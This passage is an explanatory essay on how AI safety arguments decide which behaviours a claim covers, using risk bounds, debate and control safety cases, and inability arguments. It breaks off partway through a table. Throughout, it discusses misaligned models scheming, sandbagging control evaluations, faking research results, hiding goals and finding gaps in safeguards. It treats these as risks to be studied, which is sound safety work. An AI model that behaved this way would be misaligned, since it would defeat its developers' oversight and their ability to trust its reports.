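# Worst-case and plausible behaviours in AI safety arguments: choosing which behaviours a claim covers

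## What a safety argument claims, and about which behaviours

A safety argument sets out reasons to believe that an AI system will not cause serious harm in use. Developers write one before they release a model or use it internally, and boards, auditors or regulators may read it before deciding whether to go ahead. Its fullest form is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them, and AI developers began to do so around 2024, at first mostly in sketches. The AI company Anthropic spent six months on a pilot report that *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes as the first from a leading laboratory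 to address misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Every safety argument covers some behaviours and leaves others out, whether or not its author says so. To understand that choice, it helps to distinguish a model's policy, the full rule by which it turns each situation into actions, from its behaviour, which is what it does in a particular situation or run. A coding assistant that fixes a bug has shown one behaviour. Its policy also determines what it would have done with a different bug, or if the same file had contained a password. Two models that act the same way in every situation have the same policy, even if they work differently inside.

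A model's policy, the rule that determines its behaviour, comes from training, and no engineer writes it down. The developer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well. Testers then observe perhaps millions of behaviours, but many different policies could have produced the same observations. A safety argument has to use the behaviours people have seen to support a claim about behaviours they have not seen.

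### What "the system is safe" leaves open

The claim "the system is safe" is incomplete. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, argues that no software is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim specifies which properties the system is supposed to have and what surroundings are assumed. The report's example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which worked dependably in that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically.

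In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold that safety has meaning only in relation to an environment, because that is where the hazards are. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly quotes a British military standard's definition, in which a safety case shows that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

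Anyone making a safety claim about an AI model has to say which inputs, policies, attackers and surroundings the claim covers, for example when a company lets the model write and run code on its servers.

- **Inputs.** The claim might hold for ordinary programming requests and fail for a document with hidden instructions in it.
- **Policies.** Retraining can change the policy, so an argument about one model does not carry over to the next by itself. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) extended its argument to the model Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.
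- **Attackers.** A safeguard that stops a bored customer may not stop a paid team with a month to spend. AISI asks authors to specify the limits on any red team, the people or models who search deliberately for failures, including whether they may try again after each failed attempt.
- **Surroundings.** The same policy is far more dangerous with the administrator's password than without it.

An argument's covered set is the set of policies, inputs or attackers that its claim is about. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats this as part of a safety case's scope, which it defines as the range of conditions under which the case holds. Scope is one of the four components it lists, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. Its sample scope includes an expiry rule. The sample case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and the developer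 must write a new case once users' improvements exceed that allowance.

Deciding which behaviours a safety argument covers is harder for a general-purpose model than for a reactor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes this to the traditional method's reliance on clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. Buhl and colleagues expect that authors may have to narrow the scope of their safety cases as models grow more capable, for instance to single applications, and note that this would be a loss for both developers and society.

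### No possible behaviour, or no plausible behaviour

Once the author has listed the dimensions, the argument can make one of two claims. The first, a worst-case claim, is that no possible behaviour causes harm, because the surroundings keep the damage within bounds whatever policy training produced. This claim holds for every member of the covered set, including the most harmful. The second is that no plausible behaviour causes harm, where the plausible set is what remains after the author excludes possibilities judged too unlikely or too difficult.

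Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, makes a claim of the second kind. It covers harm that comes largely from the model's own actions and excludes threats in which a human's harmful intent is central. Anthropic argues that its training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that this model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. Based on these points and its safeguards, the company judges the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible", without claiming that a model with Opus 4.6's access could do no damage. It concedes that the case is weaker for a model that misbehaves only in certain situations, because that part of the case depends more on which situations the testers tried.

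A judgement of plausibility can change in response to recent events. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its general estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

In practice, the two kinds of claim overlap. Nuclear engineers plan for what Bloomfield and Rushby call design basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami. That is a worst case, but only within the set of events that someone judged credible. Outside that set are known threats that the engineers dismissed and threats that nobody thought of. It is therefore more useful for a reviewer to ask which set the worst case was drawn from than to ask whether the worst case was considered.

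### A bound with two terms

A short piece of probability connects the two claims. Suppose the author can assign a probability to each policy that training might have produced. Let M be the largest chance of harm for any policy in the covered set, given the stated inputs, attackers and surroundings. Let q be the excluded probability, the chance that the real policy lies outside the set. Then:

P(harm) = (1 − q) × P(harm | policy inside the set) + q × P(harm | policy outside the set)

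P(harm) ≤ (1 − q) × M + q × 1 ≤ M + q

The first line splits the risk by whether the real policy lies inside or outside the covered set. The second replaces each unknown with the largest value it could have. An average over the set cannot exceed the maximum, and no probability exceeds 1. The chance of harm is therefore at most the largest chance of harm within the covered set, plus the chance that the real policy lies outside it.

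A pure worst-case claim covers every policy, so q is zero by definition. Such a claim is attractive because nobody has to estimate how probable any policy is. It still requires an estimate of how often dangerous situations arise, or a worst-case assumption about that too, though a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input in a stated set. Every narrower claim needs a probability over policies, which usually comes from a view of what training tends to produce.

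### Five policies

Suppose training could have produced any of five policies, with these probabilities and these chances of causing a serious accident during the deployment:

| Policy | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives a true risk of about 0.022. An author who knew the whole table would simply report that number. Real authors seldom know it. They can perhaps show that certain policies are fairly harmless and that the others are improbable, and the bound turns those two pieces of knowledge into a figure:

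| Covered set | Largest chance of harm inside | Excluded probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A to D | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| A to C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A and B | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.151 |
| A alone | 0.0001 | 0.40 | about 0.40 |

All five bounds are true, but they differ greatly in how useful they are. An argument's looseness is how far its bound lies above the true risk. An argument that covers every behaviour gives a bound of 0.9 when the true risk is 0.022, and few boards would approve a release on that basis. The bound would still be 0.9 if E, the worst policy, had a probability of one in a billion, because a worst-case bound does not depend on how likely the worst policy is.

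Narrowing the set lowers the bound only up to a point. Dropping E takes 0.6 off the first term and adds 0.01 to the second. Dropping D as well takes off another 0.29 and adds 0.04. Dropping C too takes off only 0.009 and adds 0.10, which raises the bound. The best set here is therefore A to C, but even its bound is nearly three times the true risk, mainly because it counts D and E as certain to cause harm.

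### Bounds that are too low

The opposite fault, false assurance, is more dangerous. A safety argument gives false assurance when its stated bound on risk is lower than the true risk, usually because the author left the system's actual behaviour out of the set of behaviours the argument covers.

The simplest way to make this error is to leave out the second term. An author who has studied policies A, B and C might write that no plausible policy has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. The statement is correct, but a reader who takes 0.01 as the risk of the deployment underestimates it by more than a factor of two, since D and E alone contribute 0.021. Nearly all the risk comes from the policies that the author set aside as implausible.

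Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases as a whole. They argue that the case too often amounts to the developer having found nothing wrong at deployment. In aerospace, by comparison, the claim that an aircraft is safe rests on engineering decisions throughout its development, and nobody would accept it just because the test planes had not crashed. In terms of the bound, an argument based on finding nothing wrong gives some information about M for the behaviours that turned up in testing, but no figure for q. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics of safety cases in other industries have long warned of a false sense of assurance.

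An author can also include the second term but get its value wrong. Suppose D's probability is really 0.40, not 0.04. D alone then contributes 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the true risk is at least 0.12 however the remaining probability divides among the other policies. The author who covered A to C still reports 0.06, at most half the true risk. The inequality still holds, and with the correct excluded probability it would have given a bound above 0.40, which would probably have stopped the release.

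An author who covered A to D would have reported 0.31 before the mistake and could safely report it afterwards, provided E is no more likely than before. Accepting the extra 0.25 in that bound means the author doesn't have to know how likely D is. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well anyone could estimate that likelihood.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, found the same trade-off in an experiment, with hypotheses about the world in place of policies. Their simulated agent chose among ten levers whose payoffs followed a hidden rule, and too large a payoff caused an explosion that ended the episode. A guardrail kept a set of rules that were plausible given the payoffs so far, and blocked any lever that was too dangerous under even one of them. When the set was very wide, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so the agent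 rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When the set was very narrow, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often caused explosions. For levers with a true harm probability of one half, the narrow set usually gave too low an estimate of that probability.

The theorem gives the width the set needs for the bound to hold with a chosen probability, but that width depends on the prior probability of the true rule, which the designer does not know. If that prior is zero, the guarantee does not hold.

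### How small the excluded probability has to be

Safety engineers dealt with this arithmetic before AI developers did. When the British authorities licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence showed the software met this requirement. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people who are fairly confident of the stronger claim can treat the weaker one as certain.

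*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when that is legitimate. If an expert is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is below y, the overall probability of failure can be as high as x + y − xy. This total is never below x, however small y is. It is the middle expression of the bound above, with x as the excluded probability and y as M. For example, an expert who believes that the probability of failure is below one in 10,000 needs 99.91 per cent confidence in that belief to treat a probability of one in 1,000 as certain.

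Excluding policies from a safety argument requires very high confidence when the risk is catastrophic. One sample objective in Buhl and colleagues is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million. If an argument meets this objective by excluding some policies, without showing anything about what those policies would do, the probability that the exclusion is wrong must also be below one in ten million. It is hard to imagine a judgement about AI training that deserves that much confidence.

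Evidence from operation can support a much lower bound on the failure rate. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. That confidence alone supports a bound no lower than about 0.0105, but fifty demands without a failure lower it to 0.00057. The calculation assumes that the demands represent real use and that every failure is noticed. A policy that behaves differently under test would break the first assumption.

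Worst-case claims are also open to some doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same split to the argument itself. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's reasoning is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction applies to a proof that harm is impossible. An author whose proof covers every policy does not have to guess which one training produced, but may still have made a mistake in the proof or misdescribed the surroundings. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions reduces this doubt but cannot remove it.

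## Deciding whether the worst case is needed

A worst-case claim loosens the bound, so an author needs a reason to make one. People who work on AI safety offer several reasons, which are easy to confuse because they all lead to the advice to assume that whatever can go wrong will. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He wrote the essay after noticing that he had made a reasoning mistake by confusing two of them.

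### Reasons for assuming the worst

One reason to consider the worst case is that an opponent may be looking for it. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check each one for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even if very few of the possible actions are disastrous, because it is looking for exactly those. A commenter on the essay adds that ordinary software users can have a similar effect without meaning harm, because pushing hard towards their own goals tends to lead them into unusual cases the programmer never considered.

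Things can also go badly without an opponent if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example is the argument that there are more deceptive policies that training could find than reliably aligned ones. If that is right, training will probably produce a bad policy, even though the process isn't aimed at producing one.

Some researchers assume the worst case because they want a general solution. Cryptographers, for example, design for an eavesdropper who reads every message. They know such eavesdroppers are rare, but a method that is secure against one will also work under milder conditions.

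Another reason is that effort does more good on some cases than on others. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. The slope of that curve at success probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 1 or 99 per cent. A small advance therefore changes the chance of success about 25 times as much in the middle of the curve as near its ends. On this argument, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should work on cases that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is nearly certain should work on cases that are better than they expect. One commenter's example leads to the same advice, although the commenter thought Shlegeris had it backwards. Another commenter made the better objection that if everyone else is already working on the cases with even odds, the next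 researcher may do more good elsewhere.

Finally, even if each possible failure is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens can be substantial. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data, but guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as that. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 per cent. A commenter had seen unlikely failures accumulate at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services. If each service works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all twelve work at once only 54 per cent of the time.

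Only some of these reasons bear on a safety argument. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, distinguishes reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on the cases where they do. The effort argument is only a reason to work on those cases. It may help a laboratory decide which research to fund, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge how dangerous a particular model is. The wish for generality helps an author in a limited way, because a pessimistic assumption saves having to defend a milder one but gives a looser bound. An opponent, a mostly bad set of possibilities and a long list of small failures do change the probability of harm.

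### Training does not look for the gap

Shlegeris had caught himself making the mistake of treating training as an opponent. A misaligned AI will look for gaps in a safeguard, so blocking most of its routes to harm achieves little if it can find one that remains. Training adjusts a model to score well and may produce a bad policy along the way, but it isn't searching for one. A bad policy that training could have produced but did not will never act, so the risk from rare bad policies depends on how common they are.

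This can make a large difference. Suppose training has a 1 per cent chance of producing a misaligned policy, and a safeguard stops 99 per cent of harmful actions, but a misaligned model will find one of the remaining 1 per cent.

| How the author treats the two steps | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Training and the model both pick the worst | 1 |
| Training picks by chance, the model picks the worst | 0.01 |
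| Training and the model both pick by chance, one attempt | 0.0001 |

The middle row is correct under these assumptions. Assuming the worst about training overstates the risk a hundredfold, and treating a misaligned model's actions as random understates it by the same factor.

The 1 per cent has to be the share of misaligned models among those that would reach deployment. A test that misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones raises that share. If 1 per cent of models were misaligned before testing, and all of them passed while half of the aligned ones failed, nearly 2 per cent of the models that passed would be misaligned.

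The distinction also determines how an author should answer a reviewer who calls a scenario far-fetched. If the scenario is an action by a misaligned model, the author can agree that the action is strange but reply that the model has reason to choose it. The reviewer then has to show that no such action exists, or that the model could not find it. If the scenario is that training produces a particular kind of policy, the author has to address how likely that is.

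### When the worst case asks too much

Several people who commented on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* doubted that worst-case standards can work in machine learning. One commenter had praised these standards for their simplicity, since proofs about average cases are often much harder. A machine-learning researcher replied that solving a learning problem in the worst case is usually impossible. The reason is the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every pattern the data could follow. Examples already seen give no information about new ones unless someone assumes a connection between them.

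The researcher's alternative was to make a few assumptions and allow the worst everywhere else. The comment's example is the researcher's own paper, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), which addresses how to estimate how often a model will be wrong on new data without having the right answers. This is impossible without assumptions, because the missing answers could be anything. The paper assumes that certain parts of the data are statistically independent once the right answer is known, but doesn't require the new data to resemble the old. The researcher concedes that even these assumptions were not really reasonable and that the method was too brittle in practice.

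Other commenters pointed out that finding the option with the best worst case is different from finding an acceptable one. Any option that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but often no option is acceptable in the worst case, and even the best one available is terrible. The five policies in the previous section had this problem, because the bound that covered all of them was 0.9.

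The comments suggest two standards that fall in between. Under the first, an author fixes the probability to exclude, then looks for the lowest bound on harm among the remaining policies. Engineers who run large websites often do something similar when they measure the delay that only the slowest 1 per cent of requests exceed. The second standard is regret, the amount by which a system does worse than some good alternative would have done. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in a world that may do anything, but it is sometimes possible to guarantee that a learner will not do much worse than a chosen alternative.

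### Where average behaviour is enough

A safety argument can do without a worst-case claim about the model in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined such settings in terms of regret in 2021, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts his definition. In these settings, people care about the system's average behaviour over a long period, and can correct bad behaviour by retraining before the harm becomes serious. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions could be catastrophic.

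The definition has a mathematical form. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, ρ the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the results. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order

ρ × k × √T

where "of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

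If an aligned system replaced the original after some number of decisions, delaying the replacement by one decision would add the loss from that decision. The total loss is the sum of these single-decision losses, so the problem is to keep that sum small while the system learns. For convex learning problems, standard results show that the sum grows no faster than √T. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for them but has not proved it.

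Suppose the system makes a million decisions, and each can cost at most one millionth of everything at stake. Then √T is 1,000. Ignoring the constant, the bound depends on the retraining delay as follows:

| Decisions before retraining (k) | Most that can be lost before retraining (ρk) | Bound on the total loss (ρk√T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% |
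| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

At a delay of 1,000 the bound is useless, because a million decisions that each lose at most a millionth of the total could add up to no more than a total loss, even if the developer never retrained. The formula improves on that trivial limit only when k is smaller than √T. In the last row, no more than 0.1 per cent can be lost before each retraining, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from this that the stakes are low.

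The loss a single decision can cause matters just as much. If one decision could destroy a tenth of the total value, the bound on total loss would exceed the total value even with retraining after every decision. The low-stakes argument therefore still makes a worst-case claim about the system's surroundings, namely that no single decision can cause a loss greater than ρ. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own retraining or take control quickly. A long series of small losses can still end badly if people do not understand what the system is doing, because their corrections will then be wrong.

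### A safety case that depends on low stakes

AISI's debate sketch shows how much work it takes to make a setting low-stakes. The sketch is about a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

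The developer trains the agent through debate. Two copies of the model argue over an answer, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and the training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best way to win. Debates continue during deployment, and the developer keeps retraining the agent on them. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
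2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only the fourth claim assumes the worst case. The developer cannot tell where the judging fails or what the resulting errors would do, so the sketch treats every error as if a highly capable opponent had chosen it. The argument is then that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which gives about ten bad actions. The argument would hold by a wide margin if a convincing fake paper needed fifty, but it would fail if the paper needed only three. Retraining may also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The argument also depends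 on the resets, because without them the agent could spread its sabotage over several runs.

An agent trained by debate still makes some errors, which add a term to Christiano's bound. If the agent is wrong in a fraction ε of cases after training, the loss is of order ρk√T + ρεT. With the numbers used above, ρT equals the whole value at stake, so an error rate of 1 per cent adds 1 per cent of that value to the bound. Faster retraining reduces the first term, but only better judging or better play can reduce the second.

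Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could yet make this argument convincingly, even for low stakes. A model might deliberately avoid certain winning strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. The sketch needs evidence that this has not happened, and they list several ideas for getting it but know of no reliable method. The sketch also needs human judgements without systematic errors, because training would teach the model to exploit those errors.

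When the stakes are high, two of the four claims fail. The fourth fails by definition, since a few errors are enough for disaster. The third fails because retraining after a catastrophic action comes too late. A model could behave well in training and then stop, either because it had been pretending or because new situations confused it, and do catastrophic damage before anyone corrected it. The developer would need some assurance in advance about how the model would behave in situations that had not yet arisen.

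The sketch offers some early ideas. The developer could hold debates about actions before the agent takes them, and have the agent propose many candidate actions for each step. This might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. Methods for finding the situations in which a model behaves badly might help with both. The sketch expresses little confidence in these ideas, and says that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings.

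### Lines drawn by plausibility

Nuclear engineers cannot rely on averages either, because a single accident can be a catastrophe. They also cannot design a plant to survive everything, so they protect it against the worst event they consider plausible. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, issued rules on where companies could build them. Applicants had to calculate the radiation doses from an accident at least as bad as any considered credible. Engineers called this the maximum credible accident.

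Modern practice uses the design basis events described earlier, one for each kind of danger, or a probability distribution over such events. Security planners do the same with attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to list enough kinds of event to cover the possibilities for an AI system. Floods can be ranked by height, so a wall that stops the largest credible flood will also stop smaller ones. It is much less clear how to rank the ways a model might mislead its users, or what would count as the largest.

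In nuclear power, the operator usually works out the design basis and the national regulator accepts or rejects it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how much risk to tolerate as a wider social and political question, since it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety considered that question, and the safety regulator later published an account of how it makes such decisions.

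Real events have exceeded the design basis. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where the operator had planned for about 6 metres. The flood cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The operator had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, but it had not built defences against one that high. The plant's defences might have held against any tsunami within the design basis, but they did not protect it from this larger one.

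Bloomfield and Rushby treat resilience beyond the design basis as a separate and harder task. Spare resources and more varied equipment can help a system survive events that nobody planned for, but they cost money and may make the system less efficient at handling expected events.

The British government makes a similar distinction for national emergencies. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes each danger through a reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register, the department responsible for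 each risk assesses its likelihood and impact, and experts from inside and outside government challenge the result.

In the current pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, and the government puts the likelihood of this scenario at between 5 and 25 per cent over five years. According to the guide, the true share falling ill could be higher or lower. A safety argument would need the chance of something worse than the scenario as its excluded probability, and the government's figure doesn't measure that. A planning document can reasonably leave it out, because its purpose is to help hospitals and businesses prepare in proportion to the danger. An AI developer who used the phrase "reasonable worst case" in a safety claim would still have to say how likely worse cases are.

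A scenario can be severe enough and still be the wrong kind. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the register's pandemic scenario before 2023 assumed an illness like influenza. Officials expected a plan for influenza to work fairly well for other airborne diseases. After COVID-19, the government switched to using several varied scenarios. An AI safety argument that considers only one route to harm, however severe, could go wrong in the same way.

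The register also treats attacks differently from accidents. For a flood or a power failure, departments use data and models to estimate likelihood over five years. For a terrorist or cyber attack, they look two years ahead and weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. The period is shorter, according to the guide, because malicious threats can change quickly. A misaligned model would need the same kind of assessment as an attacker, because how often its most harmful action would occur by chance is little evidence of whether the model would choose it.

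The register has so far handled AI mainly as a chronic risk, a slow pressure on society rather than a sudden emergency. In response to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the 2025 register already referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk. Meanwhile, developers largely decide for themselves which behaviours their safety claims must cover, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, a model it had built and wanted to deploy.

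## What inability, control and trust arguments each assume

A safety claim can assume the worst case in one respect and only a plausible case in another. For example, a developer might assume that a model is as malicious as possible while relying on tests of what it can do.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of AI systems into four kinds and illustrates each with a reason someone might be confident that a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond if free, but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, nothing stops the robber except a firm commitment to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and accepts its manager's word that the diamond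 is safe. The manager represents a second AI system that advises people on whether the first is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four kinds in this order as models become more powerful. Feakins and colleagues note that AISI built its own sketches on the same framework. The kinds differ in where they assume the worst:

| Argument | Model's intentions | Model's ability | Users | Surroundings |
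|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Worst case | Plausible: no greater than measured, plus a margin | Hostile, but no more resourceful than the testers | Close to worst case: any realistic setting, without safeguards |
| Control | Worst case for the models under suspicion | Plausible: no greater than measured, plus a margin | Hostile, but no more resourceful than the testers | Plausible: safeguards work and nobody steals the model |
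| Trustworthiness | Plausible: the model will go on behaving as it did in tests | Worst case: able to cause a catastrophe | Plausible: not much more persistent than the testers | Plausible: not too different from the tests |
| Deference | Plausible: the AI adviser is honest | Plausible: the adviser judges safety at least as well as people do | Left to the adviser | Left to the adviser |

No argument in the table makes the worst-case assumption on every point. An argument that did would have to cover a hostile model of unlimited ability, used by a determined criminal with no safeguards in place, and the only upper bound it could give on the probability of harm would be 1.

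Real arguments do not always fit a single row. Buhl and colleagues say it is debatable whether their debate sketch is about control, alignment or both, because it accepts that some of the agent's outputs will be misaligned. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* instead classifies claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and also treats overlap as likely.

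### Three factors

A formula in Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, makes the differences more exact. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

A developer can make the product small by making any one factor small. An inability argument can be that the model cannot scheme, or that it could do no serious harm by scheming. Control arguments also concern the harm a scheming model could do, but with the safeguards in place. Trustworthiness arguments concern whether the model will scheme if it can. An argument about only one factor in effect sets the others to 1, the worst case.

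Suppose the factors are 0.5, 0.04 and 0.05. The true risk is then 0.001, but the estimate from a control argument alone would be 0.05, fifty times as high. Balesni and colleagues use the formula mainly to organise the reasoning, and warn that actual estimates would very likely be miscalibrated.

*Near and medium term AI control safety cases* reduces the factors to two, what an AI can do and what it is disposed to do. Control raises the level of ability an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, while alignment research tries to make the AI less disposed to cause one. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes that developers of custom models for the US defence and homeland security departments should address both. They would have to show that the model is unlikely to be misaligned and unlikely to cause harm if it is.

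### Inability depends on knowing what harm requires

In the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if the developer published it and removed every restriction. A red team lists ways in which the model or its users might cause one, and designs safer tasks that require the same abilities. The developer trains the model on those tasks and finds that it still fails. The red team will inevitably miss some strategies, so it has to argue that it is about as good at finding them as the model and its users are. Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, which a developer could show if the model fails even at easier versions of the tasks.

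Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to this argument, a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to the best humans'. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The company reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled human saboteurs. The argument therefore depends on oversight, whereas a pure inability argument would hold without any.

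*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses two accidents to challenge the premise that causing serious harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without stealth because the companies had access to important systems and ordinary checks failed. A misaligned model with similar access might cause similar harm deliberately.

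The Knight Capital loss is below the review's $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss is above it. One good counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the premise that severe harm requires the abilities DeepMind tested in Gemini. If that premise is false, the conclusion could be wrong even if the tests measured those abilities perfectly.

The review also found the setting unclear. DeepMind described it as internal deployment, which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Android, Chrome and Search.

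### Control evaluations supply the bad intentions

A control argument usually relies on a control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would hold if the model were trying to cause harm. A red team chooses the harmful behaviour instead of waiting to see whether the model misbehaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the red team prompts or trains the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real harm.

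The evaluation therefore assumes worst-case intentions but only plausible ability. The red team makes the model hostile, but the attack is limited to what the team can devise and the model can carry out during the test. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* makes the same distinction. Control research is conservative in several ways, but it does not assume that a model has unlimited ability.

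Since the red team supplies the motive, it matters less whether the model detects that it is being tested. In an ordinary test of good behaviour, a scheming model that recognises the test can behave well. A commenter on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components*, a post about draft safety arguments for more dangerous future models, points out that a control evaluation can use visibly fake situations. But the model must still attack as well as it can. If it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

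Clymer and colleagues explain how to turn the results into a probability. Suppose the developer will withdraw every copy of the model after catching one attempt at catastrophe. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. Any other attempt fails unnoticed, and the model can try again. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is then

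s / (s + c)

If 1 per cent of attempts succeed and the developer catches 19 per cent, the chance that the model succeeds before it is caught is 0.01 / 0.20, or 5 per cent. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a real model might learn from its unnoticed failures. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some failed practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

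Suppose the developer reports this 5 per cent as a bound on the risk. How good the bound is depends on the model's real intentions and ability. If the tests underrated the model, perhaps 6 per cent of its attempts would succeed and the developer would catch only 4 per cent, which gives a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. Leaving aside honest mistakes, there are four possibilities:

| | Ability measured correctly | Ability underrated |
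|---|---|---|
| Model is benign | True risk near 0, so the bound is loose | True risk near 0, so the bound is loose |
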